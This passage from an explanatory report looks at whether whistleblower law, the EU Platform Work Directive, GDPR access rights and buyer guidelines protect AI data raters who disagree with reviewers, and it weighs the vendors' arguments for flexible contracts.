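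The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a vendor's contractor. An earlier version of the bill also covered some contractors and unpaid advisers, but lawmakers narrowed it. The act probably doesn't cover an xAI tutor either, even though the lab employs tutors directly, unless the job involves that kind of safety work.

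The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines in terms of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a developer has broken the act's transparency rules, but not a rater's complaint that the guidelines overvalue long answers.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help more raters. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, and it defines an employer broadly enough to include a vendor. It would protect workers who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers couldn't sign these protections away, and a company couldn't force them into arbitration over retaliation.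 The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Suppose a nurse rating medical answers finds that reviewers keep overturning votes against an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. If the nurse told the vendor and nobody responded, the bill might protect the nurse for reporting the problem to a federal agency, but not for simply voting against the answer. A whistleblower also has to recognize the danger and decide to report it, while raters mostly defer through small choices that nobody would think of reporting.

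Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has protected contractors who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover telling a reporter or posting a confusing guideline in a public forum.

### Europe's right to reasons

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals more directly with removal. Member states had to write its rules into national law by December 2, 2026. A rater generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so raters in a country that missed the deadline may not yet be able to use these rights.

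The directive covers platforms, wherever they are headquartered, that organize paid work done in the EU and use automated systems to monitor people or to make or support decisions about them. Outlier appears to fit this description. A Kenyan who used an Italian account through a proxy wouldn't be covered, because the work takes place in Kenya.

Under the directive, people who work for a platform through an intermediary, such as a staffing agency, must get the same level of protection as people the platform hires directly. This matters in chains like the one from Google to GlobalLogic to an agency, although the directive would apply only if the work took place in the EU and one of the companies counted as a platform. The lab, as the buyer of the service, normally wouldn't have to explain a rater's removal.

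Several rules apply to contractors as well as employees. A person, not software alone, must decide whether to suspend or close an account. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give the rater written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The rater can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms must also provide a way for workers to contact one another privately, which would make it easier for raters to compare their experiences.

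A team lead who removed someone purely on a hunch might not have to give reasons under this rule, but it would probably apply if the lead had consulted a dashboard of agreement scores.

A vendor's written reasons for removing raters could make the remaining raters more honest or less, depending on what the reasons are. In an earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of removal made each disagreement with a reviewer cost a rater $2.52 on average. If the reasons showed that the vendor removed people only for fraud, raters could disagree at almost no risk. But if the reasons were mostly low agreement scores, and raters concluded that the chance was really one in 200, the average cost would rise to $12.60, and raters would know for certain that deferring to reviewers was in their financial interest.

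The right to a review is similarly weak if the second person checks the disputed ratings against the same reviewer's answers, because the rater will lose again. In a fair review of a preference comparison, the second person would check whether the rater had read the responses and could give a sensible reason for the choice.

European raters can also use the GDPR, which gives people access to the personal data companies hold on them. That might include agreement scores and records of overturned ratings. Tighanimine and colleagues found that one former Sama worker's file listed a performance rating of 0 alongside a raise of 1,400 Kenyan shillings. The workers said nobody had explained how managers calculated their scores. The requests took from November 2024 to March 2025, so few people who had just lost their income could count on an answer in time.

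The GDPR complaints against Scale AI could test some of these practices. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes Reuters, reports that noyb wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks and monitors people. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow a worker during a session. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to Popular AI.

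### The vendors' case for flexible contracts

Vendors can fairly argue that the work is intermittent. A lab may need a thousand chemists for two weeks and none the week after, and a vendor that had to keep them on salary would charge more or refuse the order. Sacra's *Surge AI labor misclassification risk*, written for investors, predicts that treating annotators as employees would raise the cost of every project and make it harder to expand quickly. Vendors might respond by hiring fewer people in California.

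Some workers like the arrangement. The survey report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity is highly critical of the industry but has a section on how workers value flexible and accessible work. A Longreads excerpt from Dzieza's reporting mentions a playwright who makes $10,000 a month.

But flexibility also shifts the risk of having little work from the vendor to the rater. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available. People in that position may be reluctant to upset whoever assigns the tasks.

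Employment doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Tighanimine and colleagues report that one worker's contract was renewed twice for a year, then for a week. A vendor could keep contracts short and still better protect honest raters by guaranteeing payment to the end of each batch regardless of their agreement scores, except in cases of fraud.

Vendors also argue that being able to remove raters easily keeps out bad work. AlgorithmWatch found a market in borrowed accounts, and a Remotasks manager recalled 800 spammers arriving at once. A vendor that couldn't remove such people quickly would sell worse data.

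Giving reasons needn't slow this down much. If checking an account and writing the explanation took 15 minutes, 800 accounts would take 200 hours, or one working day for 25 people. That would cost little compared with paying 800 spammers for a week. Detailed reasons could help cheaters avoid detection next time. The vendor could reduce this risk by naming the rule and the disputed tasks without listing every signal it used, although a court might find this too vague.

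### Guidelines, direct channels and worker associations

Labs can also change how they buy ratings without waiting for a law. In 2022, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, published guidelines on buying data work. They advise buyers to pay at least a local living wage, run a pilot first, test the instructions, choose suitable workers, and set up regular communication with them. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, adopted the guidelines and took part in a case study about doing so.

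Pilots and tested instructions should reduce instruction drift. The effect of higher pay is less certain, because a rater with a better-paid job also has more to lose by upsetting a reviewer. The case study describes how DeepMind changed its procedures but doesn't measure whether raters became more candid. DeepMind's adoption of the guidelines also doesn't mean that every Google vendor followed them. Raters for Google's Gemini have since described five-minute targets and instructions that were hard to apply.

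Outside ratings can have some effect on vendors, but a vendor may slip back once nobody is watching. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers, initially found that Sama met none of its standards. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, Sama made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but its score later fell to 3.

A direct channel would let raters reach the lab without going through a team lead. The InstructGPT raters had a chat room with OpenAI's researchers. A lab with thousands of outside raters could instead put a button in each task for reporting a bad instruction. If 10,000 raters each sent one report a month and the lab spent two minutes reading each, it would need about two full-time employees for this work. The lab should hide the sender's name from the vendor, and the NDA should explicitly allow such reports.

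The channel would work best for confusing instructions, which make raters' work harder. It would work less well for a reviewer's known preference, because raters who have learned to satisfy the reviewer may prefer the status quo.

Workers can also compare experiences through associations. In Kenya, these include the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association. AFP reported in 2025 that the Data Labelers Association was considering legal action against Remotasks. The workers who requested their records from Sama and Teleperformance also made tutorials so that others could do the same. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has organized Google's raters, but contractors who join an association lack the legal protection that employees have when they organize.

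An association of raters could investigate whether a vendor removes people for challenging reviewers, which no single rater can see. Suppose 10% of the people on a project had recently challenged a reviewer, but 40% of those the vendor removed had done so. That would suggest that people were losing work for disagreeing, although weak raters might both argue more and deserve removal more often. The association would need records from raters who stayed as well as those who left, and its own records could be skewed because people who lose work after an argument are probably the most likely to join.
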